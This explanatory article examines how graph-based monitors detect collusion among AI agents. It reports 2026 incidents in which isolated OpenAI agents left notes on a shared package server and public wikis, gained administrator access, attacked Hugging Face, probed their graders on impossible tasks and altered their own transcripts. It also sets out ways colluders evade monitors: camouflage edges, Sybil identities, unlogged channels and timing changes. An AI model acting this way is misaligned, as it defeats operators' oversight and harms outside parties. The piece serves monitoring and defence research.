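# How robust are graph-based monitors for detecting collusion among deployed AI agents?

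## How a graph monitor for AI agents works

A graph monitor is software that looks for secret cooperation among AI agents by examining who deals with whom. AI agents are programs, now mostly built on large language models, that carry out tasks on their own by calling software tools, sending messages and buying services. The monitor stores each agent as a node and each recorded message, payment or exchange of data as an edge between two nodes. The resulting network is an interaction graph (a communication graph if its edges are messages, a transaction graph if they are payments). The monitor scores nodes, edges or groups in this graph and raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold. Fraud investigators have long used the same idea on bank accounts and product reviews. It is much less clear how well it works when colluders know about the monitor and adapt to it.

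One reason to use graph monitors is that AI agents can make more payments and send more messages than people can review. In mid-2025 the Base blockchain had recorded only about 1,500 payments through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for online services in cryptocurrency. By the third quarter of 2026 the total had passed 138 million, according to Grigera Naón's *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (2026). More than 87% of the payments were for less than ten cents, and no person approves each purchase. The total probably overstates agents' activity. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) warns that an interested party can manufacture such payments, and *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) concludes that most x402 volume does not come from agents. But even if agents made only one percent of the payments, that would be more than a million. Agents can also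 send many messages. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents sent over 70,000 messages and files on a hidden board, so many that METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relied on other AI agents for much of the analysis.

No published study appears to have tested a graph monitor against adaptive colluding agents in a deployment of that size. Much of the evidence therefore comes from related fields, especially fraud and intrusion detection, and its application to AI agents is an inference.

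### What counts as collusion

Collusion here means agents secretly working together towards a goal that their operators or the system's rules do not allow. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025), which studies agents that spread misinformation or manipulate an online marketplace, defines it in nearly the same way but adds that the colluders benefit at the expense of others.

Not everyone agrees that the definition of collusion should include secrecy. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier definition by Foxabbott and colleagues (2023) that leaves secrecy out because the harm occurs whether or not the agents hide what they do. Rose and colleagues emphasize communication, without which, they argue, agents are merely coordinating or cooperating. Under their working definition, a group colludes when its members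 have all communicated with one another, even if only through intermediaries or by observing each other's past actions, and all take the harmful action. Ideally, they would also require that the messages caused the harm, but they dropped that condition because checking it means rerunning the episode with a message removed, which an observer often cannot do. A graph monitor has the same limitation, since it records contact and may record harm, but the connection between the two has to be inferred.

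Permitted teamwork is the most common behaviour that resembles collusion. Five agents writing one piece of software will message each other all day, and a graph of those messages has the same shape as a graph of five agents planning a fraud. The difference is what the operator allowed, which the edges do not record. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, call this the boundary problem. They suggest a baseline of honest behaviour for each domain, but concede that one may not exist for new uses of agents. The same gap makes it hard to obtain ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of which agents really colluded.

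Many agents making the same mistake can also look like collusion. Suppose a thousand copies of one model read the same faulty price list and all overpay the same seller. The transaction graph then has a thousand edges leading to one node, even though the agents made no agreement with each other. Idowu and colleagues describe the general problem as distinguishing coordination from correlation, since shared training data, similar architectures or a common environment can produce matching behaviour.

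Tacit collusion is collusion without communication. Each seller watches the others' prices and works out separately that undercutting them is unprofitable. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites research on German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms that had no channel between them. A communication graph of those algorithms would have had no edges. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "tacit" more loosely, for sellers whom nobody has instructed to coordinate. Its three simulated sellers could broadcast messages to one another, and those broadcasts would add edges to the graph, so the case is not tacit under the first definition.

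Agents can hide a signal inside ordinary text, a practice known as steganography, which can defeat a monitor that reads the text. A graph monitor can still record that one agent sent another a message without decoding it. If the signal is in the size or timing of a bid, the graph monitor loses that advantage because there may be no message to record.

### From log to alarm

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for teams of language-model agents and reports trials of it on an email assistant and on Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose agent team.

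A graph monitor starts by logging what the agents do. SentinelAgent collects events through hooks in the agents' software and converts them into graph elements in near real time. Idowu and colleagues say a platform should log messages between agents with their timestamps and routing, actions such as bids and payments, and every read or write to shared memory. An interaction that is not logged cannot become an edge in the graph, and later steps cannot recover it.

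The designer then chooses the nodes and edges, which determine what kinds of collusion are visible in the graph. If two agents exchange information by editing the same document, a graph with only agents and messages does not show the exchange. Including documents as nodes adds a short path between them. In SentinelAgent, agents and tools are nodes, and messages and tool calls are directed, timestamped edges. The software builds one graph before the agents start, containing every interaction the system's architecture allows, and a second during the run from the interactions that occur.

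Bahi's survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes fraud graphs in which two accounts may be linked by a payment, an address, or a device. A shared device is stronger evidence of collusion than a single transaction, and a graph that merges all these relations into one kind of edge loses that difference. A sudden burst of activity can also be evidence of collusion, and a temporal graph preserves this information by recording when each edge occurred.

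SentinelAgent then scores the activity in two ways. It uses language models to judge the content of what agents say and do, and it compares each task's route through the graph with a library of known attack routes. The email assistant shows why He and colleagues wanted both. In the attacks, as in permitted work, an email arrived, one agent classified it and another answered it, so the shape of the graph could not separate the two cases. Detection depended on judging the content of the messages and tool calls.

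The monitor raises an alarm only when a score crosses a threshold, and setting that threshold requires judging whether missed attacks or false alarms are worse. He et al. considered treating every route outside the expected ones as a potential attack, but rejected the idea because of the false alarms it would cause. Their monitor instead checks any suspicious route again, more strictly. If it still finds nothing wrong with the individual steps, it passes the case to a person.

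The last step is to respond to the monitor's signals. Idowu and colleagues propose closer scrutiny after a weak signal, an audit or restricted communication after a stronger one, and sanctions only at high confidence. Sanctions can also escalate, from moving an agent away from valuable transactions to permanently excluding it.

SentinelAgent caught the attacks in both case studies, but this is weak evidence that it can detect collusion. The attacks that He and colleagues describe start with a malicious email or user request, not with agents conspiring, and the design assumes that nobody has tampered with the monitor or the infrastructure it runs on. The case studies are best read as showing that the pipeline can be built.

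### Two ways to score a graph

SentinelAgent uses language models to read content. Monitors for large populations more often score the structure of the graph, and there are two main ways to do this.

Dense-group search looks for a set of agents with unusually many edges among themselves. A common measure of density divides the number of edges inside the group by the number of its members. Ten agents who have all dealt with one another share 45 edges, which gives a density of 4.5. If agents in the wider population have four contacts each on average, the density of the whole graph is only 2, because each edge connects two agents. A simple algorithm called peeling finds dense groups by repeatedly removing the agent with the fewest edges and recording the density of what is left. When no agents remain, it reports the densest set it found. The algorithm needs no past examples of collusion, but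 it doesn't consider which agents are allowed to work together, so an honest team of ten who all deal with one another also scores 4.5.

A graph neural network (GNN) learns from examples instead. It starts with a list of numbers for each agent, its features, such as the age of the account or the share of its payments that come straight back. It then updates every agent's numbers in rounds, by a procedure called message passing (these "messages" are steps in a calculation and have nothing to do with messages between agents). Leaving out the features of the edges, one round is:

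$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \text{UPDATE}\Big(h_v^{(l)},\ \text{AGGREGATE}\big\{h_u^{(l)} : u \in N(v)\big\}\Big)$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ stands for the numbers describing agent $v$ after $l$ rounds, and $N(v)$ for the set of its neighbours. AGGREGATE summarises the neighbours' numbers, for instance by averaging them, and UPDATE combines that summary with the agent's own numbers. After one round an agent's description reflects its direct contacts, after two rounds their contacts as well, and so on. A final step turns the description into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the two functions until known colluders score high and known honest agents score low. Bahi notes that confirmed cases of fraud are few and expensive to obtain, so designers commonly give the rare positive examples extra weight and use the graph to spread information from a few labelled nodes to many unlabelled ones.

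GNNs can fail to distinguish between different group structures, which matters for detecting collusion. For example, six agents with identical features could form two closed trios or a single ring of six. In both deployments, every agent has exactly two identical-looking neighbours, so each round of message passing produces the same numbers and the GNN cannot tell the deployments apart. Bahi describes the general limitation that message passing falls short when the answer depends on counting structures such as rings or cliques (groups in which everyone has an edge to everyone else). Designers can work around this by counting triangles separately and supplying the count as a feature.

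### The assumption underneath

Dense-group search and GNNs both rely on colluders having more links to each other than chance would predict. Dense-group search looks only for this pattern. GNNs treat linked agents as likely to be alike, so they rate an agent as more suspicious when its contacts are suspicious.

A group of agents is more usefully compared with honest agents in similar jobs than with chance, because honest agents do not mix at random. They cluster by owner, by task and by the services they buy. If 100,000 agents had four randomly chosen contacts each, any ten of them would share about 0.002 edges on average. Fifteen edges among ten agents would stand out against that average, even if the agents were honest and linked only by a shared owner or task. Idowu and colleagues say the baseline for honest agents may be missing.

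Colluders can also coordinate with few direct links. The definition that Rose and colleagues use requires only that a path in the communication graph connect every pair of members. Ten agents in a chain satisfy it with nine edges and a density of 0.9, well below the background of 2 in the example above. A group that knows how the monitor works can arguably do without most of the forty-five edges that would expose it, although its communication would be slower and it would depend more on each member.

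### What an attacker can change

In an evasion attack, colluders change their behaviour so that the data they produce misleads a finished detector. Idowu and colleagues expect agents to add noise to their actions or rotate their patterns over time. The best-known form in fraud is camouflage, where colluders add ordinary-looking interactions to resemble honest participants. Suppose a colluder has four partners, each with a suspicion feature of 0.9. A GNN that averages over neighbours would get 0.9, but adding sixteen honest contacts with a value of 0.1 lowers the average to 0.26. Bahi describes the usual defence, which is to aggregate only over neighbours that pass a test of relevance, but colluders can then try to add contacts that pass the test. Camouflage is less effective against dense-group search, since edges to outsiders do not reduce the number of edges inside the group.

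A poisoning attack changes the data used to train a detector. A monitor that learns normal activity from last month's logs will also learn from any undetected collusion in them. The risk grows the more often the operator retrains the monitor, but an operator facing opponents who adapt has good reason to retrain often.

Sybil accounts are multiple accounts or identities controlled by one party. They let a colluder spread its activity over several nodes so that none stands out, or supply contacts that appear independent. This is easier with AI agents than with people. Idowu and colleagues note that a developer can copy an agent, alter it slightly or restart it at almost no cost, so an agent with a bad record can return as a new agent with no record.

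Finally, colluders can use a channel that is not logged. This may be any resource that several agents can both write to and read from, including one that its designers never considered a means of communication. A better scoring method may recover a group that evades detection by thinning out its edges, but it cannot recover edges missing from the log, so the only remedy is to log more.

Researchers describe the strength of an attack by its budget, the number of edges, nodes or features that the attacker is assumed to be able to change. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a detector's decision. Whether a budget is realistic depends on how hard each change is to make. Colluding agents can add edges by making small camouflage payments. A thousand payments of ten cents each cost at most 100 dollars, and less if some of the money goes to accounts the attacker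 controls. Removing edges is harder, since the agents would have to forgo the interaction or tamper with the log. A budget that treats additions and deletions as equally hard will probably understate what colluding agents can do by adding edges.

An adaptive attacker designs its behaviour around the defence it faces. Testing against one is much harder than replaying old attacks, because each defence needs a new attack. There is some evidence about agents that only know they are being monitored, though it comes from monitors that read a model's internal activity instead of a graph. Rose and colleagues report that Das and colleagues (2026) found that when colluding agents learned of the monitoring, the detector still largely ranked collusive cases above innocent ones, but the share it caught at a fixed threshold could drop sharply. If graph monitors behave similarly, an operator who set the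 threshold using agents unaware of the monitor would miss many colluding agents that knew about it.

Agents can adapt to a monitor without reasoning about it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cautions developers against optimising agents on the monitor's signal, because this gives the agents an incentive to collude in ways that are harder to detect. A company that retrains its agents after every alarm could accidentally train them to evade the monitor.

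### Rare colluders and false alarms

Even if colluding agents don't adapt to evade a monitor, most of its alarms can be false because collusion is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 agents collude, and the monitor catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the 99,900 honest agents. It raises 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct.

Recall is the share of colluders that the monitor flags (95% here), and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct (9%). Plain accuracy, the share of all agents classified correctly, is nearly useless here because a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate, compared with 99.0% for the monitor in the example.

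Many studies instead report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen colluder scores higher than a randomly chosen honest agent, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Bahi attributes its popularity in fraud detection to the fact that it does not depend on any one threshold. AUROC also does not depend on how rare colluders are, but the share of alarms that are correct does. If half of the agents in a laboratory test collude, the same monitor, with its recall and 1% rate of false alarms unchanged, is right in 99% of its alarms. A reader who sees only that result would not know that the share falls to 9% when colluders are rare.

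For half of the alarms among the 100,000 agents to be correct, the operator would have to cut false alarms from 1% of honest agents to about 0.1% without losing any recall. Otherwise, the operator has to choose a response that suits the lower precision. Automatically excluding every flagged agent would remove more than ten honest agents for every colluder, whereas examining the 1,094 flagged agents more closely is manageable and takes far less work than examining all 100,000. Grouping the alarms may help, since colluders have partners and a false alarm may stand alone, but an honest team that looks suspicious will tend to trigger several alarms together.

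If the colluders adapt and recall falls from 95% to 50%, the monitor raises 1,049 alarms instead of 1,094, and fewer than 5% of them are correct. Because the number of alarms drops by only about 4%, an operator who tracked only that number would hardly notice that the monitor was missing half of the colluders.

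## OpenAI's agents and their hidden message boards, 2026

Unlike the monitor in the last example, OpenAI had no record of which agents dealt with one another between May and July 2026, when agents it had meant to keep apart left notes for each other on a shared package server and public wikis. These agents were part of OpenAI's internal training and evaluation runs, not customer products. Those that used the package server in July ran without the safeguards that OpenAI adds to its products. Neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators describe a graph monitor in use at the time, so any account of what one would have caught is an inference from records pieced together afterwards.

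### Notes in a package server

A package server stores copies of software libraries so that programs can install them without going to the internet. Each of OpenAI's agents worked in its own container, a closed-off software environment, but many containers fetched packages from the same server with the same login. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the first message dates from 12 May. An agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, reasoned that another agent might have it, and left a request on the server. The next day other agents found similar notes and added their own. The login for installing packages also allowed agents to write files, so they could leave messages without breaking in.

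OpenAI later reviewed the agents' reasoning and found that in training they often wrote to shared infrastructure to store something for themselves or to test a system. Other agents found these traces and sometimes concluded that they were not alone and could collaborate. The first edges in a collusion network can therefore come from agents that had no plan to collude. Over one training run, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious cases, such as passing data to another agent, rose sharply.

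### Warnings, a repair and a new board

OpenAI staff saw parts of this early on. Around 26 May, an internal team saw some cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the board. On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network, and responders traced the activity to an evaluation whose agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

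Late on 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the server. Responders then found that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took it offline and had a rebuilt server running early on 6 July. By then OpenAI had stopped giving new runs the shared login, blocked the weaknesses the agents had used, and restricted the requests they could make. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why the communication mattered. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), an outside analysis of several such incidents, likewise concludes that the evaluations restarted before OpenAI had connected the shared communication with the agents' repeated probing.

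Agents started a new message board on 8 July, less than three days after the rebuilt server came online. They wrote messages in folder names, whereas earlier agents had left notes in files. OpenAI dates the first entry to 16:01 UTC. METR, which investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, places the first real message at about 23:00; in the hours before it, one agent had made only test entries. A smaller board that used another method had started about five hours before the first real message.

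This is the clearest evidence so far that agents can find another channel after an operator closes one, but it does not show colluders studying a monitor and working around it. OpenAI was repairing a security hole, not trying to stop the messages. The agent that started the main board did not know about the smaller one and was looking for a way to cheat on a task it could not solve. OpenAI adds that the model behind most of the agents had trained during the weeks when the old board was in use, so the model may have kept the habit after the messages were gone. Still, a monitor that watched only for notes in files would have missed the new board, much as it would have if the agents had set out to evade it.

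### How the board grew

METR reports that 53 agents posted 1,188 messages within three hours of the first one. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the attackers were trying to learn how their test's automated scorer worked. Many had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

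One agent became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had at some point received work that originated with it. A monitor that ranked agents by their outgoing links would probably have flagged it, but shutting it down would not have removed the agents that sent the other 90%. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July, and other agents led the attack.

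### The wiki posts

The wiki episode was a separate incident, probably involving a different group of agents. In September 2026, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* reported roughly 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, most of them on a nearly abandoned German-language wiki for programmers. The agents had to answer timed questions from public websites, and OpenAI had meant them to read the web but not write to it. They used the wiki to trade answers and ways around their restrictions.

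The four researchers behind the report call this collusion because the agents cooperated to gain an advantage that their developers had not intended. It is less clear that they gained one. Lütje (2026), in *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, examined 510 groups of agents whose posts contained some trace of their progress and found no robust sign that coordination was associated with greater progress. The posts do not include the agents' real scores, so the analysis could have missed a benefit.

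The wiki is also a more direct example of adaptation than the package server. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, counts about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. On 19 June, agents noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and began making backup copies with names starting with ZZZ, so that these would be deleted last. The edits stopped almost completely on 22 June, one day after the wiki's first visits from internet addresses linked to OpenAI, and collusion.wiki suggests that OpenAI intervened.

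### A graph with no edges

OpenAI meant every run to be separate. In July it launched tens of thousands of agents, so the intended communication graph had tens of thousands of nodes and no edges. Dense-group search finds nothing in such a graph, and a GNN has no information from neighbours to combine.

Collusion is usually hard to distinguish from permitted teamwork, but OpenAI permitted no contact between these runs, so a single real edge between them would have justified an alarm. OpenAI now plans to treat unauthorised coordination between runs as a trigger for escalation. However, the edge is hard to record because the agents did not send anything to each other directly. One agent wrote to a stored object, and another read it later.

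As with agents that edit a shared document, the remedy is to make the objects nodes too. In this agent-and-object graph, the edges are timestamped reads and writes. A monitor can then link agent $A$ to agent $B$ whenever $B$ read something that $A$ had already written:

$$A \to B \quad \text{if, for some object } o,\quad t_{\text{write}}(A,o) < t_{\text{read}}(B,o)$$

The two agents do not have to be running at the same time. On 19 July, agents in a separate run, built on a different internal model, found material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator access. This rule would have recorded that connection, which would not have appeared in a log of messages between live agents.

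METR later rebuilt many such links by matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them. It traced 93 of 100 randomly sampled messages to the exact action that produced them. The information needed for the missing edges therefore existed, although METR found it in the agents' transcripts and not in a live feed from the server. If OpenAI had collected the same reads and writes as they happened, the graph would have shown within three hours that 53 supposedly isolated agents were writing to the same board. That was about two days before agents first extracted data from Hugging Face, early on 11 July.

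This estimate was made in hindsight, and a monitor that reads content might have done just as well. OpenAI believes the system it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

The investigators' transcript searches are further evidence for following objects. OpenAI first chose about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and these held only about 30% of the attack activity. A simple search for runs that mentioned the board's location later found the agents that wrote well over 95% of the board's messages. That search was possible only because the investigators already knew the location, which a live monitor would have had to discover.

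### Packages that every agent fetches

One objection is that honest agents share objects too. Suppose 10,000 agents install the same popular library. A monitor that links any two agents that touched the same object would draw almost 50 million links from this library alone. The 1,200 agents on the message board could add at most about 720,000 links, less than 1.5% as many. A few popular libraries would connect nearly all the agents, and a search for dense groups would then return most of them.

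The objection defeats that naive version but applies much less to the rule above. An outside developer wrote the library and the 10,000 agents only read it, so it creates no link between them. But a package server saves a copy of a library when somebody first requests it. If the log counts this as a write, the first agent to install the library is linked to each of the other 9,999. The operator cannot simply discard these traces, because METR found that some agents used them to pass messages.

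A plausible filter would check whether a stored entry matches a package that exists outside the server, which would separate copies of real libraries from the board's messages. Giving popular objects less weight, as some fraud detectors do, would also reduce the false links, but it could have hidden the board once hundreds of agents were using it. It would also leave substantial weight on rare objects, which agents with the same task may well fetch independently.

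METR's initial impression was that, excluding messages, fewer than 5% of the entries in the part of the server that held the main board came from legitimate use, and that most of the rest related to cheating on cybersecurity tasks. If so, a monitor confined to that area would have had little innocent traffic to sort through. However, this impression rests on a sample that an AI model selected, and it covers one storage area after the agents had filled it, so it does not establish how many false alarms a monitor of the whole server would have raised on a normal day.

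Another problem is deciding what counts as reading a message. An agent that opened the board received a long list of folder names, which exposed it to thousands of messages at once. Linking it to every author on the list would connect almost all participants to one another. In one analysis, METR counted a message as read only if the agent had engaged with it non-trivially, and it needed AI models to judge this from the transcripts. A graph monitor could use exposure to choose which runs to examine this way, but exposure alone would not identify which messages changed an agent's behaviour.

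A later experiment, *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), ran 70 agents at a time, all using Claude Haiku 4.5, in separate containers on an offline network. One configuration line listing a shared board was enough for agents to start coordinating on it. But none of the 233 agents that held a key opened the board, so none shared its key. A graph of writes would show the activity on the board, but only the reads would show that it had not reached the key holders.

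### What read logs add

The German wiki's operator published a log of page requests as well as the saved edits, so we can estimate how much a monitor loses without read logs. Lütje compared the two and found 3,103 names in the edits and 7,254 in the request log, so a graph built from edits alone would have fewer than half as many nodes as one built from the request log. At least 2,578 of the names in the request log were never used to save a page or open an edit form on the wiki. A graph built only from writes would miss agents that collect other agents' answers without writing anything themselves.

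The request log also records page requests made before the first post by 1,034 of the 1,140 names that took part in coordination. They therefore had an opportunity to learn from others, but the requests don't establish that others influenced them. Lütje looked at newcomers whose first page did not contain a marker that many agents used in their posts. Of those that later adopted the marker, 40.2% had previously requested other pages containing it, compared with 31.7% of those that never adopted it. Lütje at first thought agents had picked up the marker from one another, but withdrew that interpretation because agents with similar habits may simply have chosen similar pages.

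*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) gives copying a larger role. An agent on the wiki could look only at the page it was editing and the list of latest edits, so the record contains what it could have seen before it wrote. If copying explains the collective behavior, a format can spread through hundreds of agents without agreement among them, and a cluster in the graph would be evidence of contact but not of a joint plan.

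Testing whether agents have more contact than chance would produce is also harder than it looks. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) warns that observations from a network are not independent, since one busy agent or page can affect many of them. It recommends permutation tests, which reshuffle the data many times to find how often a pattern as strong as the observed one appears by chance.

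### Who keeps the log

Both incidents also show how easily a graph's nodes can fail to match individual agents. Lütje estimates that roughly a thousand agents were behind the 3,103 names on the wiki, or about three names each. This splits an agent's activity across several nodes, as Sybil accounts do, even if the agents changed names for innocent reasons. On the package server, the shared login made many agents look like one user.

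Names that agents choose for themselves are an unreliable way to identify them. METR found that each name on the July board usually referred to the same agent, but on 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another's name. Nineteen agents then published keys for signing their messages to prevent impersonation. An operator would do better to give each run its own identity and have the infrastructure attach it to every request.

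The same applies to the record of what each agent did. METR found that agents had altered parts of their own transcripts in about 7% of those it examined, though the cases it found were small tests and easy to spot. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the graders and monitors use a different record from the one METR received. Many agents also edited log files inside their own containers, but this did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded separately. A graph monitor should likewise take its edges from the server or the network, not from an agent's own account of its actions.

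Even a server's log is trustworthy only while the agents do not control the server. METR worked from a copy of the board made on 20 July, after agents had gained enough access to delete or change messages. METR considers significant tampering unlikely but cannot rule it out. Sending each log entry immediately to a system the agents cannot reach would protect entries made before a break-in, but not those a compromised server produces afterwards.

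The log also has to cover more than one place. On 20 July OpenAI disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and METR found that some agents had exchanged files through outside services. The wikis were also outside OpenAI's infrastructure. By 10 September volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), although much of it was unconfirmed and most of the new sites had no known link to a particular company. OpenAI could not have relied on the owners of all these sites for logs, but Willison infers that the wiki agents' traffic passed through an OpenAI proxy, a server that relays requests to the internet. If so, the proxy's log could have supplied the missing objects, with each outside page as a node and each request as an edge.

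## Coordinated accounts on Moltbook

Moltbook exists for agents to interact, whereas in OpenAI's runs contact between agents was a warning sign. The site is a forum modelled on Reddit that opened in late January 2026. Only AI agents are allowed to post, but people can watch. Agents write posts in topic communities called submolts, comment on each other's posts and vote. Moltbook soon reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups, but De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) count only about 185,000 active agents in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*. Meta bought the site in March, according to Reuters' *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (2026).

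Posts and comments on Moltbook are public, so outsiders can build a graph from them. Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) released one in *MoltGraph*. It covers 30 days from 28 January and contains 11,874 agents, 57,465 posts, 101,500 comments and 162,024 time-stamped edges. Agents, posts, comments and submolts are all nodes. Most edges record what agents did, and 3,100 record which posts appeared in 31 snapshots of the site's feeds.

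MoltGraph leaves out much of the site's activity. It contains 158,965 posts and comments from 30 days, while Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days that include those 30. Votes are probably missing as well. MoltGraph has a type of edge for them, but Moltbook's public interface gives only vote totals, not who voted (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026, *Let There Be Claws*). MoltGraph also has only 158,924 edges for agents' actions, about one for each post or comment, which leaves hardly any room for votes. A group that only upvoted its members' posts would probably not show up in the graph.

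### Five agents in ten minutes

Mukherjee and colleagues look for coordination in the timing of agents' actions. They define a coordination episode as at least $k$ different agents acting on the same post or comment within $\Delta$ minutes, with defaults of $k = 5$ and $\Delta = 10$. They merge overlapping windows on the same post into one episode.

Suppose a marketer's five accounts comment on the marketer's own post at 12:01, 12:02, 12:04, 12:06 and 12:09. This is an episode of five agents that lasts eight minutes. To turn episodes into an agent-to-agent graph, the researchers link every pair of participants, so this one adds ten edges. The weight of the edge between agents $i$ and $j$ is a sum over all the episodes they share:

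$$w_{ij} = \sum_{E \,:\, i,j \in E} \log(1 + |E|)$$

Here $|E|$ is the size of the episode. Each pair in the example gets a weight of log 6, or about 1.8. If the same five accounts do this on two more posts, each pair's weight rises to about 5.4.

If five unconnected agents comment at the same five times on a post warning about a security flaw, the rule produces the same episode and the same ten edges. Such innocent bursts are probably common, because many agents follow a Moltbook instruction file, described by Zerhoudi and colleagues, that tells them to check the site every 30 minutes. If 1,000 agents do this at random times, about 333 check in any ten minutes. If 2% of those comment on a particular new post, it gets about seven comments, enough for an episode. Agents also respond fast, with a median wait of 55 seconds for the first comment among posts that received any.

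Repeated meetings should help separate the marketer's accounts from strangers, but strangers whose timers go off at nearly the same moment may also keep meeting on new posts. Pairs in larger groups also get more weight, even though meeting in a crowd is weaker evidence of a connection. A pair in a group of 100 gets log 101, or about 4.6, more than two and a half times the weight of a pair in a group of five.

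Price and colleagues took the opposite approach for a graph that links agents who posted in the same submolt. They gave each shared membership less weight the more agents the submolt had. Without a correction like this, one general submolt dominates the graph. Their graph of 10,191 agents had about 32 million edges, linking more than 60% of all possible pairs. The popular software packages on OpenAI's server would cause the same problem.

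### What the rule finds

With the default settings, Mukherjee and colleagues found 5,479 episodes on posts, with an average of 8.78 agents and a duration of about four minutes. The short duration partly reflects the rule, which leaves out slower coordination. They then compared the coordinated posts with others from the same submolt and a similar time. The coordinated posts had 506% more engagement in their first five days, or about six times as much, and 243% more exposure in the feed snapshots. The researchers also varied the rule:

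| Agents needed ($k$) | Window | Post episodes | Extra early engagement | Extra exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 min | 7,485 | 487% | 185% |
| 3 | 10 min | 5,010 | 436% | 166% |
| 5 | 5 min | 3,040 | 413% | 126% |
| 5 | 10 min | 5,479 | 506% | 243% |
| 7 | 5 min | 3,211 | 402% | 112% |
| 7 | 10 min | 2,058 | 352% | 102% |

Coordinated posts do better under all six settings, although the default gives the largest differences. With a ten-minute window, the rule unexpectedly finds more episodes at $k = 5$ than at $k = 3$, even though any window with five agents also has three. This may be because the looser rule merges separate bursts into one long episode. Either way, the number of episodes is a poor measure of how much coordination took place.

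The extra engagement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the rule selects posts that already have many comments. The average post in MoltGraph has about 1.8 comments. A post with 8.78 commenters has nearly five times as many even if nobody else comments, so the burst itself could account for much of the 506%. The extra exposure is harder to explain this way, but a post that Moltbook shows prominently will both appear in more snapshots and attract more bursts of commenters. Mukherjee and colleagues accordingly describe both results as associations, not as effects of coordination.

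Many of the episodes also depended on accounts linked to the platform. The X account of Moltbook's creator was linked to 2,328 of the agents, while no other X account was linked to more than four. The researchers attribute this to maintenance and testing. When they excluded activity linked to the platform, the number of coordinated posts fell by more than half, from 5,479 to 2,375. The extra engagement fell from 506% to 365%, and the extra exposure from 243% to 105%.

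### Labels without ground truth

For most accounts, outsiders don't know who is working with whom, so MoltGraph uses substitute labels. It labels a post suspicious if Moltbook has marked it as spam and at least $k$ agents interacted with it within the window. It labels an agent suspicious if the agent repeatedly joins such bursts of interaction. Mukherjee and colleagues call these labels weak and warn that they do not establish intent. Agents without a suspicious label may also be colluding.

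A spam flag describes only the post, so it doesn't show how the agents commenting on it are related. If five honest agents quickly reply to a scam with warnings, their comments also form a burst on a spam post. If real collusion is rare, innocent bursts like this could make up most of a monitor's alarms.

Mukherjee and colleagues did not train a detector, but the labels would make one hard to evaluate. A GNN with the spam flag and the number of early commenters among its features could match the labels almost perfectly by relearning the rule that produced them, and a high AUROC would show only that it agreed with the rule. Dropping those two features would not fully solve the problem, because the edges of the agent graph come from the same bursts.

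The labels are least useful against colluders who adapt. Ten accounts that comment six minutes apart finish within an hour but never form an episode under the default rule. They are therefore labeled negative, and a detector that correctly flagged them would get a worse score. Spreading out the comments slows the colluders somewhat but requires no extra accounts or messages. Mukherjee and colleagues assume that an attacker may change its timing, group size and targets, but do not test such an attacker.

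Some campaigns on Moltbook could have escaped the rule without trying to evade it. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in one sample. When more than one of them commented on a post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. But four accounts cannot form an episode by themselves when $k$ is 5. The largest operation identified in *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) published the same cryptocurrency command 2,411 times under 136 names. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) describes two spam campaigns that peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute. Even a campaign of this size may produce no episode, because it can spread across thousands of posts without five agents appearing on any one of them.

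Zhang and colleagues looked for a broader set of signals: duplicate text, accounts active in the same ten-minute periods, numbered names, and agents that reply to themselves. They found at least one of these signals in 13.7% of agents. This figure doesn't estimate how many colluded, because honest agents can share a template and replying to oneself involves no other agent. Colluders could also avoid several signals by varying their names and wording.

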